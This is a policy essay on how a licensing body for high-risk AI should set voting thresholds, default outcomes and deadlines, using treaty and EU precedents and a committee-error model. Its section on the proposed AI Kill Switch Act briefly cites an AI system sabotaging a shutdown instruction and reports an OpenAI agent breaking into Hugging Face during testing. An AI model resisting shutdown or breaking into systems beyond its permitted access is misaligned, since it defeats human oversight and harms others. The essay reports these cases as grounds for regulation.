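# Licensing high-risk AI without a single veto: voting rules, advance commitments and legitimacy

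## What a licensing body would decide, and who decides now

A licensing body for high-risk AI would be a public authority whose permission a developer needs before training or releasing an AI system. Governments run such bodies for nuclear reactors, aircraft and new medicines, but none runs one for AI. In 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publicly argued for licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of frontier AI rules. If the body has more than one member, its founding text (its charter) also needs a decision rule for combining the members' judgements into one answer. The rule matters most when members disagree, which they often will with AI because there is little evidence about how dangerous a model will be before it exists.

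Suppose a firm asks such a body for permission to start a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the body's charter requires a licence for any run above 10²⁶. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its size in arithmetic operations is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. Two teams of evaluators have studied the firm's plans and tested its previous model. One team expects the new model to be able to break into well-defended computer networks unaided, and doubts that the firm can prevent the model from being stolen. The other team has read the same test results and thinks the safeguards will hold. The body's fifteen members must decide, and nine favour the run while six oppose it.

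The licensing body owes the firm a licence decision, which is a binding yes or no to one named training run or deployment, possibly with conditions. (Deployment means putting a model to use, either by selling access to it or by using it inside the firm.) A false approval licenses something that is too dangerous, and a false refusal stops something acceptably safe. A body may find it hard to learn from its refusals, because a false approval may leave an accident to investigate, while a false refusal leaves only a model that nobody built and the firm's word that it would have been harmless.

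The threshold is the number of votes k that a decision needs out of n members. With a threshold of 8 of 15, nine votes are enough and the run goes ahead. With a threshold of 10, it does not, and the six opponents form a blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a decision. When votes are equal, a blocking minority has n − k + 1 members, here 15 − 10 + 1 = 6. With a threshold of 15, every member holds a veto, the power to block a decision that all the others support.

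Now suppose that the charter requires ten votes to refuse an application as well as ten to approve it. A nine-to-six vote then decides nothing, and the outcome depends on the charter's default rule for when the body reaches no decision. That rule may require the firm to wait or allow it to switch on its machines. The wording of the charter can therefore change the outcome even when the evidence, the members and their votes stay the same.

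### Why neither extreme works well

In a simple model, each member estimates the danger of the run and votes yes if the estimate is below a limit that all fifteen accept. With the members ranked from least to most worried, a run that needs k votes goes ahead exactly when the kth member finds it acceptable. The deciding member is therefore the least worried one when any one authority may approve (k = 1), the middle one under a simple majority (k = 8), and the most worried one when all must approve (k = 15).

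Adding members makes both extremes worse. Each new member raises the chance that somebody has badly misjudged the danger, and at either extreme one bad estimate is enough to decide the outcome.

Self-interest causes further problems. If approval from any one authority is enough, a firm will apply wherever it expects the most lenient treatment, and an authority that wants the investment has a reason to be lenient. If every member must agree, one member can withhold its vote to protect a domestic competitor of the applicant or to extract a favour unrelated to AI.

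There is a reasonable case for the cautious extreme, in which the most worried member decides, if a false approval could kill a great many people. But a body that can almost never approve a system gives firms and governments a strong reason to stay outside it, and it protects nobody if they do. Designers therefore look for a threshold between the extremes.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, is currently close to the permissive extreme, because each developer approves its own training runs. A run goes ahead if even the least cautious capable firm is willing to start it, and a more careful firm can hold back only its own work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that his company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (post reproduced in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*),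 but no law required its competitors to wait.

### The law in late 2026

The main federal text in the United States is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It sets up a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The whole arrangement is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The section does not ban licensing, and it cannot stop Congress from creating a licensing power.

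Practice may be stricter than the text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) remarks that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which would be odd if that approach were purely voluntary. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*, the sponsors of another bill claim that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither proves much, since the first is a passing remark and the second comes from politicians arguing for a law. If they are right, though, officials are already holding back particular models under powers that Congress wrote for other purposes.

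In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about internal and external auditors. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors.

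California, New York and Illinois have gone further by requiring disclosure. According to a July 2026 legal briefing on Mondaq, all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California and Illinois place the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Firms must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, and its attorney general can seek civil penalties. Developers must publish a report on a new model before deploying it, but no official has to approve the report. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027, according to Tam in *United States*. The Illinois audits begin in 2028.

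The European Union comes closer to a power of refusal. Its AI Act sets the threshold for the largest general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers above it need no permission in advance, but under Article 93 the European Commission can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the Act's original timetable, these powers began in August 2026. They let the Commission close the European market to a model, but not stop a training run in the United States.

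### What Congress has proposed since the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By early December, three substantial frontier AI bills were circulating. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

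Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that amounts to licensing, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. Its sponsors also want emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues reasonably regard as the bill's biggest problem.

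The older FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan revised the bill in November. According to her November 19 summary, the new version would leave stricter state laws in force, whereas the July text would have overridden some of them (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Her Republican co-author has not formally joined the new version.

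Other proposals differ in how hard they make it to block deployment. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model before deployment, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. But the bill defaults to approval if the government misses its deadline, since the developer could then go ahead, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports.

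Unlike a licence, the AI Kill Switch Act would let a system run until an official orders it to slow down or stop. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary of homeland security could give the order after, for instance, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or its unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, even though the breach that prompted it, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, began inside a test of an unreleased model.

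Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which stopping a model would take two authorities. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could request a halt, and a federal judge in Washington would have to grant it. Either could therefore keep the model running, so the draft guards mainly against false refusals. Amodei's outline of 30 November also includes government authority to block unsafe models.

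The most restrictive proposals here are bills that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. They would halt all training at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework, which is not yet a bill, is the only scheme here in which a large body would vote. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

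As their sponsors and the press describe them, none of these proposals would create a case-by-case decision on whether a firm may begin a training run, as in the opening example. Nearly all of them also leave the final decision to a department or its secretary. Part of the attraction is that a single official needs no voting rule. But one person's misjudgement then settles the matter, and the president's preference may also settle it, since the president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will.

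It is doubtful that any of this will become law. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, then 67 there and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, overcoming a filibuster would take four Republican senators, and overriding a veto would take eleven, plus about 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks the 60 votes are probably attainable but an override would be pretty hard.

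### How many developers would need a licence

A US licensing body would start with perhaps four to six regular applicants, and an international one would add the largest Chinese developers. In July 2026 only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to the Mondaq briefing, and no fuller count has replaced that one. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure and counts later substantial modifications towards it, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as the four firms that the $500 million revenue test in an earlier draft would cover. The September accord adds Meta and Nvidia. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would bring in more applicants.

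The caseload would grow faster than the list of firms. Analysts cited in the Mondaq briefing project about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which means roughly 170 new models in three years, or 57 a year. If each needed one licence for training and another for deployment, the body would face about 113 decisions a year, a little over two a week. Fifteen people with a good staff could manage that, but they could hardly hold a long hearing for every case.

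### Proposals for an international body

Once several governments share the decision, they need voting rules, since few would leave it to one foreign official. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would inspect the largest AI projects and could restrict deployment. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues would have an international organisation certify countries and leave each to regulate its own firms. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would reserve the most advanced work for a single international laboratory and forbid it everywhere else. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, combines national licences with an international commission that sets the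 compute limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published a draft treaty in 2025 under which member states would ban training runs above a fixed size.

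## What happens when the body does not decide

A licensing body fails to decide when neither side has the votes it needs, or when the matter never comes to a vote. Under default refusal, the applicant must then wait until the body approves, while under default approval the applicant may go ahead unless the body stops it. Lawyers call permission that results from a missed deadline "deemed approval". A charter can also pass an undecided case to somebody else, as the European Union does with pesticides and genetically modified crops.

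### One vote under four rules

Suppose that the fifteen members vote on a training run, and seven vote yes, four vote no and four abstain. The result depends on which of these rules the charter contains:

| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of those voting approves | 7 of 11 | Approved |
| Approval needs 8 of all 15 members | 7, one short | Refused |
| Rejection needs two-thirds of those voting | 4 of 11, with 8 needed | Approved |
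| Approval needs 10 of all 15 members | 7, three short | Refused |

The two majority rules differ only in how they treat abstentions. If the charter requires a majority of votes cast, abstentions don't count, but if it requires a majority of all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. A charter that requires only "a majority" doesn't specify which rule applies, and this will lead to a legal dispute when the vote is close.

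The rejection rule favors the applicant so strongly that a run can go ahead even when most members oppose it. If all four abstainers switched to no, eight of the fifteen members would be opposed, but rejection would take ten votes. The ten-vote approval rule favors opponents just as strongly. A run with nine supporters and six abstainers fails, although nobody has voted against it.

When everybody votes, the default applies only if the threshold is above a bare majority. With fifteen votes cast and eight needed, one side always wins. If approval and refusal each need k votes out of n, the body reaches no decision when the number of yes votes is anywhere from n − k + 1 to k − 1, a range of 2k − n − 1 possible results. With n = 15, there are four such results for k = 10 (six to nine yes votes) and eight for k = 12.

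A rough way to compare two drafting choices is to count the yes-vote totals at which each changes the outcome. Raising the approval threshold from eight to ten, with refusal as the default, changes the outcome at eight and nine yes votes. Keeping the threshold at ten but making approval the default changes it at six, seven, eight and nine, which are also the close results likely in hard cases. Drafters who bargain at length over eight or ten but leave the default to the rules of procedure are therefore neglecting the more important choice.

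### Two rules for starting an inspection

Two arms-control treaties have opposite rules on nearly the same question, whether international inspectors may enter a country that another country accuses of cheating.

Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope.

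Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state that requests an on-site inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members, and the Council has 96 hours to decide (CTBTO, 2023). Without those votes, preparations stop and the request lapses.

Specialists call the chemical rule a red-light procedure and the nuclear rule a green-light one. An inspection under the chemical rule would go ahead even if 30 of the 41 members of the chemical weapons Council voted to stop it and the other 11 abstained. The test-ban Council has 51 members, and if 29 voted for an inspection and the other 22 abstained, it would not take place.

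Both treaties bar the accuser and the accused from voting, but neither lowers the number of votes needed. When both countries sit on the Council, a nuclear inspection needs 30 votes out of 49, and stopping a chemical one takes 31 out of 39. Excluding a member therefore favors the default outcome, just as an abstention does. The same would happen in an AI body that asked members with a conflict of interest to withdraw. If two of the fifteen members withdrew under a ten-vote approval rule, the applicant would need ten votes out of thirteen, and the number of members needed to block approval would fall from six to four.

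No real case has yet tested either rule. The test-ban treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, but no state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses why the United States, which had intelligence about particular Syrian sites, fired missiles at them in 2018 without first requesting an inspection.

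The reason is not a lack of preparation. Member states have told the Convention's secretariat at several review conferences to be ready for such an inspection, according to a readiness report from the organisation that implements the Convention (OPCW, 2025). But the secretariat cannot open an investigation on its own initiative, as its head reminded the Council in a published statement (OPCW, 2025). Even the most permissive voting rule has no effect if nobody requests an inspection. A firm that wants a licence will apply for one, but nobody has the same incentive to request a review of a model already in use. The charter should therefore let the licensing body's own staff open a review.

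The test-ban treaty is also useful for what happens after an inspection begins, because its default changes from one stage to the next:

| Question before the Council | If the Council does nothing | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection? | No inspection | 30 in favour |
| Continue after the first progress report? | It continues | 26 against |
| Allow drilling? | No drilling | 26 in favour |
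| Extend it beyond 60 days? | It ends on schedule | 26 in favour |
| End it early, as the inspectors recommend? | It ends | 34 against |

The Council has 72 hours for each question after the first. It must vote in favour before an intrusive activity can start or become more intrusive. Work already under way continues unless a majority objects, but the inspectors can end it unless two-thirds of the Council overrule them. A drafter could apply this pattern to AI almost unchanged, replacing the inspection with a training run and the inspectors with evaluators.

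### An expert recommendation that changes the default

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company or state that wants to explore there submits a plan of work, which goes first to the Legal and Technical Commission, an expert body, and then to a Council of 36 member states. The annex to the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) contains the voting rule.

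If the experts recommend the plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members present and voting reject it. That two-thirds must include a majority in each of the Council's four chambers, which are groups of states with similar interests. If the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. If the experts recommend against the plan or make no recommendation, it passes only if two-thirds of the votes are in favour, and a majority in any one chamber can stop it.

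Requiring a majority in each chamber makes rejection much harder than a two-thirds vote alone would. Three of the chambers have only four members each, and one of those represents the states that have invested most in seabed mining. If all 36 members vote, two of the four investor states can block the rejection of a recommended plan even when the other 34 members want to reject it, because a two–two split is not a majority. Without the chambers, blocking a rejection would take 13 votes.

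Under the Agreement, an ordinary Council decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and a chamber can block it only if a majority there votes against it. A two–two split in a small chamber therefore does not block the decision, which favours the applicant whether or not the experts have backed the plan. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, mistakenly describes every chamber as having to vote in favour before anything can pass.

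Much of the decision thus moves to the Commission, which votes by simple majority. This arrangement is defensible when the question is mainly technical and the activity is exploration. It would be riskier for a large training run, since a narrow majority of experts could give the applicant an advantage that a clear majority of the governing members could not remove. The rule also has a political purpose. The Agreement's preamble lists wider participation among its aims, and states with mining interests had more reason to join a body that could not easily refuse them. The United States stayed out anyway, and some mining firms have since sought permission outside the regime.

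An AI body could let an unfavourable expert report make refusal the default in cases that would otherwise pass, rather than letting a favourable one make approval the default. Routine updates to a licensed model, for instance, could go ahead after 30 days unless the evaluators objected. If they did, the update would go to a full vote, in which the firm would need ten supporters.

### "No opinion" in the European Union

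European governments often fail to decide on pesticides and genetically modified crops, and the European Commission then decides for them. National representatives vote in committee on a proposal from the Commission. Approving or rejecting it takes a qualified majority, normally 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population. If neither side has that majority, the result is "no opinion". If an appeal committee also reaches no opinion, the Commission may adopt its proposal.

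In February 2014, under an older version of the procedure, ministers voted on whether farmers could grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507. Nineteen countries opposed it, five supported it and four abstained. Under the weighted votes then in use, the opponents had 210 votes out of 352 and needed 260 to reject the crop. The law therefore required the Commission to authorise the crop, although two-thirds of the governments had voted against it.

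The applicant first sought permission for the maize in 2001, and in 2013 it won a ruling from the EU's General Court that the Commission had failed to act. The Commission still held back, and in 2017 it was still putting the maize to national representatives. A legal duty to decide is much weaker than deemed approval, which needs no official's signature.

Abstentions largely decided the EU votes on glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. In June 2016, 19 countries supported extending its approval, 2 opposed it and 7 abstained. Because Germany and Italy were among those abstaining, the supporters fell short of the required 65% of the EU population, and the Commission extended the approval itself. In November 2017, a five-year renewal failed with 14 votes in favour, 9 against and 5 abstentions. Less than three weeks later it passed by 18 to 9 with one abstention, mainly because Germany switched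 from abstaining to voting yes. The supporters then represented about 65.7% of the population, just above the threshold.

The next renewal came up in November 2023. By press counts, 17 countries supported another ten years, 3 were opposed, and 7 abstained, including Germany, France and Italy. The supporters were 63% of the countries but had only about 42% of the population. The Commission renewed the approval until December 2033 on its own authority.

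The Commission says it had to adopt 17 such measures in 2015 and 2016, on products like glyphosate and genetically modified crops, without a majority of governments for or against. It disliked taking the blame, so in 2017 it proposed that the appeal committee ignore abstentions and publish each country's vote, but this had not become law by the 2023 vote. If abstentions had been ignored in 2023, governments would have approved glyphosate by 17 to 3. It would have stayed on sale either way, but national governments would have been accountable for the decision.

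Passing undecided AI cases to a director or a minister would avoid paralysis in the same way, but it would also give members a reason to abstain. A government that privately wants a model approved but fears its voters can abstain and let the official approve it. If members expect the official to approve every undecided case, approval becomes the default in practice, whatever the body's charter provides.

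### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) probably has the most one-sided default in international law. When two governments have a trade dispute, a panel of experts writes a report on who is right, and the whole membership adopts it. Before 1995, under the WTO's predecessor, adoption required consensus, so the losing government could block the report. WTO members now adopt a report unless they all agree not to, and the winner is very unlikely to agree. The same "reverse consensus" rule applies when a government asks for a panel or for permission to retaliate.

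No government has ever blocked a report this way, but governments found another way to stop the process. A party can appeal, and WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. Appointing judges to the WTO's Appellate Body still requires ordinary consensus. The United States refused to agree to new appointments, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. A losing government could then file an appeal that the Appellate Body could not hear, which prevented members from adopting the report against it.

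An automatic default does not prevent delay if someone can hold up the steps that come before it. If an AI charter guaranteed a firm an answer within 60 days of the evaluators' report, anyone who could delay the appointment of evaluators could also delay the answer.

Reverse consensus would be a poor rule for granting licences, because a single supporter could get any run approved. It suits findings of fact better. The body could accept its evaluators' report unless every member voted to reject it, and then vote on the licence in the ordinary way. Members could still disagree about how much danger is acceptable, but no single member could stop the body from considering an unwelcome test result.

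### New runs and systems already in use

If the body does not decide on a new training run, refusing it by default is the better choice if one accepts that a wrong approval could do far more damage than a wrong refusal. A firm that gets no answer loses time and some expensive computing capacity, but it can apply again with better safeguards. Once a dangerous model exists, thieves may copy it, and no licensing body can recall the copies.

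Default refusal adds little safety if the delay hands the lead to a less careful developer that needs no licence, perhaps in another country, as it may. Somebody who thinks that the next generation of models is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe would also reach a different answer, because they would expect the delay to do more harm than good. The default suits training runs above a high size limit, where the danger is greatest and the applicants are best able to wait, but it would be hard to justify for every small experiment.

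If the members split over a model that is already deployed, it should normally keep running on its existing terms, unless its licence has an expiry date. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has the same default. Withdrawing the model suddenly could itself do harm, because hospitals, banks and software companies may have built their work around it. The body also has evidence from actual use, which it lacks for an untrained model.

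But a firm should not be able to earn this protection just by signing up customers quickly. If widespread reliance keeps a model running, the firm has a strong reason to spread it before the regulator has reviewed it properly. The charter can limit this risk by protecting only the version, safeguards and uses in the original licence, and by treating a large increase in capability as a new application. An intermediate default would keep a disputed model available to existing users whose work depends on it, but bar the firm from adding new customers until the body decides. The case for letting a model continue is much weaker if its developer uses it only internally, because a pause would harm few outsiders.

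The test-ban treaty's rule on ending an inspection is a good one to borrow for cases where evaluators find a serious flaw in a popular model and the members cannot agree what to do. The evaluators' recommendation to suspend the model would take effect after 72 hours unless ten of the fifteen members voted to keep it running. This gives the evaluators a lot of power, but only to suspend models, and the members can override them if enough members think the alarm is false.

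### Who gains from delay

The main objection to default refusal is that it gives a veto to anyone who can cause delay. Members can stay away, evaluators can leave a report unfinished, and a government can withhold classified test results. Whoever appoints the members can leave seats empty. If the charter requires ten of fifteen votes and four seats are vacant, it takes only two opponents to block a run instead of six, and with six vacancies no run can get a licence at all. The Sanders and Casar bills have a similar weakness, since anyone who held up the new department's budget could prolong the bills' halt on large training runs.

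Default approval does not solve the problem, because delay then helps the applicant. A firm can send the evaluators more documents than they can review or answer their questions on the last day, and a government that dislikes regulation can cut the body's staff. If the body decided only 80 of the roughly 113 cases a year projected earlier, the other 33, or 29%, would go ahead without a decision. These would probably be the hardest cases, since those take longest. The American AI Security Act, which also defaults to approval, would run this risk.

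A deadline can instead force a vote. The chair would have to put the application to the members by, say, the sixtieth day, and any member who wanted to stop it would have to vote against it in public. The clock should start only when the staff certify that the application is complete, and it should pause while they wait for an answer from the firm. If the body still missed the date, a new run would stay on hold, but the firm would get written reasons for the delay and could ask a court to order a vote. The maize case suggests that courts are too slow to be the main remedy.

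Counting only the votes cast would also weaken the delayers, because empty seats and abstentions would no longer have the same effect as no votes. If approval requires two-thirds of those voting, the run with seven yes votes and four abstentions still fails, because it has 7 of 11 votes and needs 8. It would pass if one abstainer voted yes, giving it 8 of 12, whereas the rule of ten out of all fifteen would require three more yes votes. The charter would also need a quorum, so that a handful of members could not approve a dangerous run while the rest were away.

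Another way to avoid deadlock is to lower the threshold over time. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that the United States helped to found in the 1960s, did this under its interim agreements. According to Forethought, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant at least some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and the Americans no longer needed any European support. This prevented deadlock, but it also let the United States get its way by waiting two months. If an AI charter let the threshold fall from ten votes to eight after 60 days, any eight members who favoured a run would have little reason to accept conditions to win over a ninth and a tenth.

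## How many votes an approval should need

Suppose that two reviewers independently approve 80% of safe training runs and 20% of dangerous ones. If either can approve a run alone, 96% of safe runs go ahead, but so do 36% of dangerous ones. If both must approve, the figures fall to 64% and 4%. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) gives the formulas behind this comparison. Neither rule is always better. Requiring both approvals is worthwhile only if the harm prevented by stopping dangerous runs exceeds the benefit lost by blocking safe ones.

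Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to committees of any size. They studied firms choosing investment projects, but the problem is the same, because some proposals are good, some are bad, and no reviewer can reliably tell which. They call an organisation a polyarchy if any one unit can approve a project, and a hierarchy if the project must pass every level in turn. Frontier AI is currently a polyarchy, since each developer approves its own runs. A licence that needed approval from an evaluator, an agency and then a minister would be a hierarchy. If each of the three were as reliable as the reviewers above, only 51% of safe runs would get through.

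### Deriving the threshold

Let each of n members vote yes with probability s if the run is safe and d if it is dangerous. Let q be the probability, before anyone votes, that the run is dangerous, L the loss from a false approval and B the loss from a false refusal. Assume for now that the votes are independent, so that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Assume also that members vote according to their own evidence, though they may have reasons not to.

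The body should approve a run if the odds of danger, multiplied by L, come to no more than B. Those odds start at q/(1 − q). Each yes vote multiplies them by d/s, which is less than one, and each no vote multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − s), which is more than one. Taking natural logarithms (ln) turns the multiplication into addition, and k is then the smallest whole number at or above:

[ln(L/B) + ln(q/(1 − q)) + n·ln((1 − d)/(1 − s))] / ln[s(1 − d)/(d(1 − s))]

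The terms are easier to understand if all n members start by voting no and then switch to yes one at a time. The numerator measures how far the body is from being able to approve when everyone votes no. Its first term reflects how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. The second reflects the odds of danger before the vote and is negative if danger is less likely than safety. The third is the combined weight of n no votes. The denominator is the reassurance the body gains from each switch, so the division gives the number of switches needed for approval.

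The result can be larger than n, in which case even a unanimous yes is not reassuring enough and the body should refuse everything. Sah and Stiglitz, whose condition for the best committee rule rearranges into this formula, leave that case out, but it is hard to ignore for AI. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule for a more general committee, whose members may differ in skill. When they do, the better judges' votes should count for more.

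### A body of fifteen

Suppose n = 15, s = 0.8, d = 0.2 and q = 0.1. These values only illustrate the formula, as nobody has measured them for AI. Each yes vote then divides the odds of danger by four, and each no vote multiplies them by four.

If a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the formula gives 8.4, which rounds up to nine votes. A ratio of 1,000 gives ten votes, and a ratio of one million gives twelve. If wrongly refusing a run costs society $1 billion, a ratio of 1,000 means a $1 trillion disaster, and a ratio of one million means a loss several times the world's annual economic output.

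| Votes needed | Best if L/B is between | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (far below 1) | 96% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 2 and 36 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 9 | 36 and 576 | 0.08% | 98% |
| 10 | 576 and 9,216 | 0.01% | 94% |
| 11 | 9,216 and 147,000 | 0.001% | 84% |
| 12 | 147,000 and 2.4 million | 0.0001% | 65% |
| 15 | 600 million and 9.7 billion | almost 0% | 4% |

If any one of the fifteen members could approve a run, the body would let through about 96% of dangerous runs, and if all fifteen had to approve, it would refuse about 96% of safe ones. Requiring ten votes avoids nearly all of both mistakes. With the 57 new runs a year projected earlier, a tenth of them dangerous, a body using this rule would approve a dangerous run about once in 1,500 years.

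The nine-to-six vote from the beginning would leave a 1 in 577 chance that the run was dangerous. The vote should pass if approving a dangerous run is less than 576 times as bad as refusing a safe one, and fail if it is more than 576 times as bad.

Since a yes and a no cancel out in this example, only the lead matters. At a ratio of 1,000, the supporters need to be at least four votes ahead, or five if an odd number of members vote. Sah and Stiglitz found that, in general, when members are equally prone to both errors, the best threshold rises by half a vote for each new member. A body of 25 would therefore need 15 votes, or 60%, whereas a two-thirds threshold fixed in its charter would require 17. The two-thirds rule is too lenient when few members vote. If only nine vote, a proposal can pass by six to three, but the formula requires seven to two. A charter could avoid both problems by requiring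 a minimum lead as well as a quorum.

### When one member can decide alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why the one-vote rule does so badly even if everybody means well. In their model, several people could each take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates its value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful by one standard deviation of the error, a single person wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 93% with fifteen.

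Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the person with the most optimistic estimate decides. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who introduced a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not.

The paper treats a veto as the same problem in reverse. Its example is the UN Security Council, where some vetoes may reflect an honest misjudgement of the common good and not only national interest.

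People who know they are in this position could correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, two people should each act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four people should each act only if theirs is at least one standard deviation above zero. Unlike a licensing vote, this correction relies on each developer holding itself back and knowing roughly how many others face the same choice.

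*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that lone dissenters have done the world a lot of good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their proposed remedy. This is a fair objection to a general rule of deferring to the group. Most inventions and heresies do limited damage if they go wrong and can do great good, so L/B is low and a low threshold is right. The objection is much weaker for a training run whose results nobody could take back.

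### When members share the same mistake

The ten-vote rule works so well in the example only because the members' errors are independent. Each member wrongly approves one in five dangerous runs, but ten members seldom make that mistake on the same run. The same reasoning underlies Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows how many fallible people can outperform one and is the best known of the results reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*.

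Now suppose that one time in ten all fifteen members copy the same evaluation, which wrongly clears a dangerous run 20% of the time, just as any one member would. The body then approves 2% of dangerous runs for this reason alone. The ten-vote rule's error rate rises from 0.01% to just over 2%, nearly 180 times as high. With the same caseload as before, the body would license a dangerous run about once every nine years.

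Raising the threshold hardly helps. Even if all fifteen members must vote yes, the body still approves 2% of dangerous runs, because members who copy one report all vote the same way, and it refuses 89% of safe ones. Only refusing every application would bring the share of dangerous runs approved below 2%. If a false approval were 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, refusing everything would be better than the ten-vote rule, with an average loss per application of 0.9 times B instead of 2.1 times B. At that ratio, the ten-vote rule would be better only if copying occurred in fewer than about 4% of cases.

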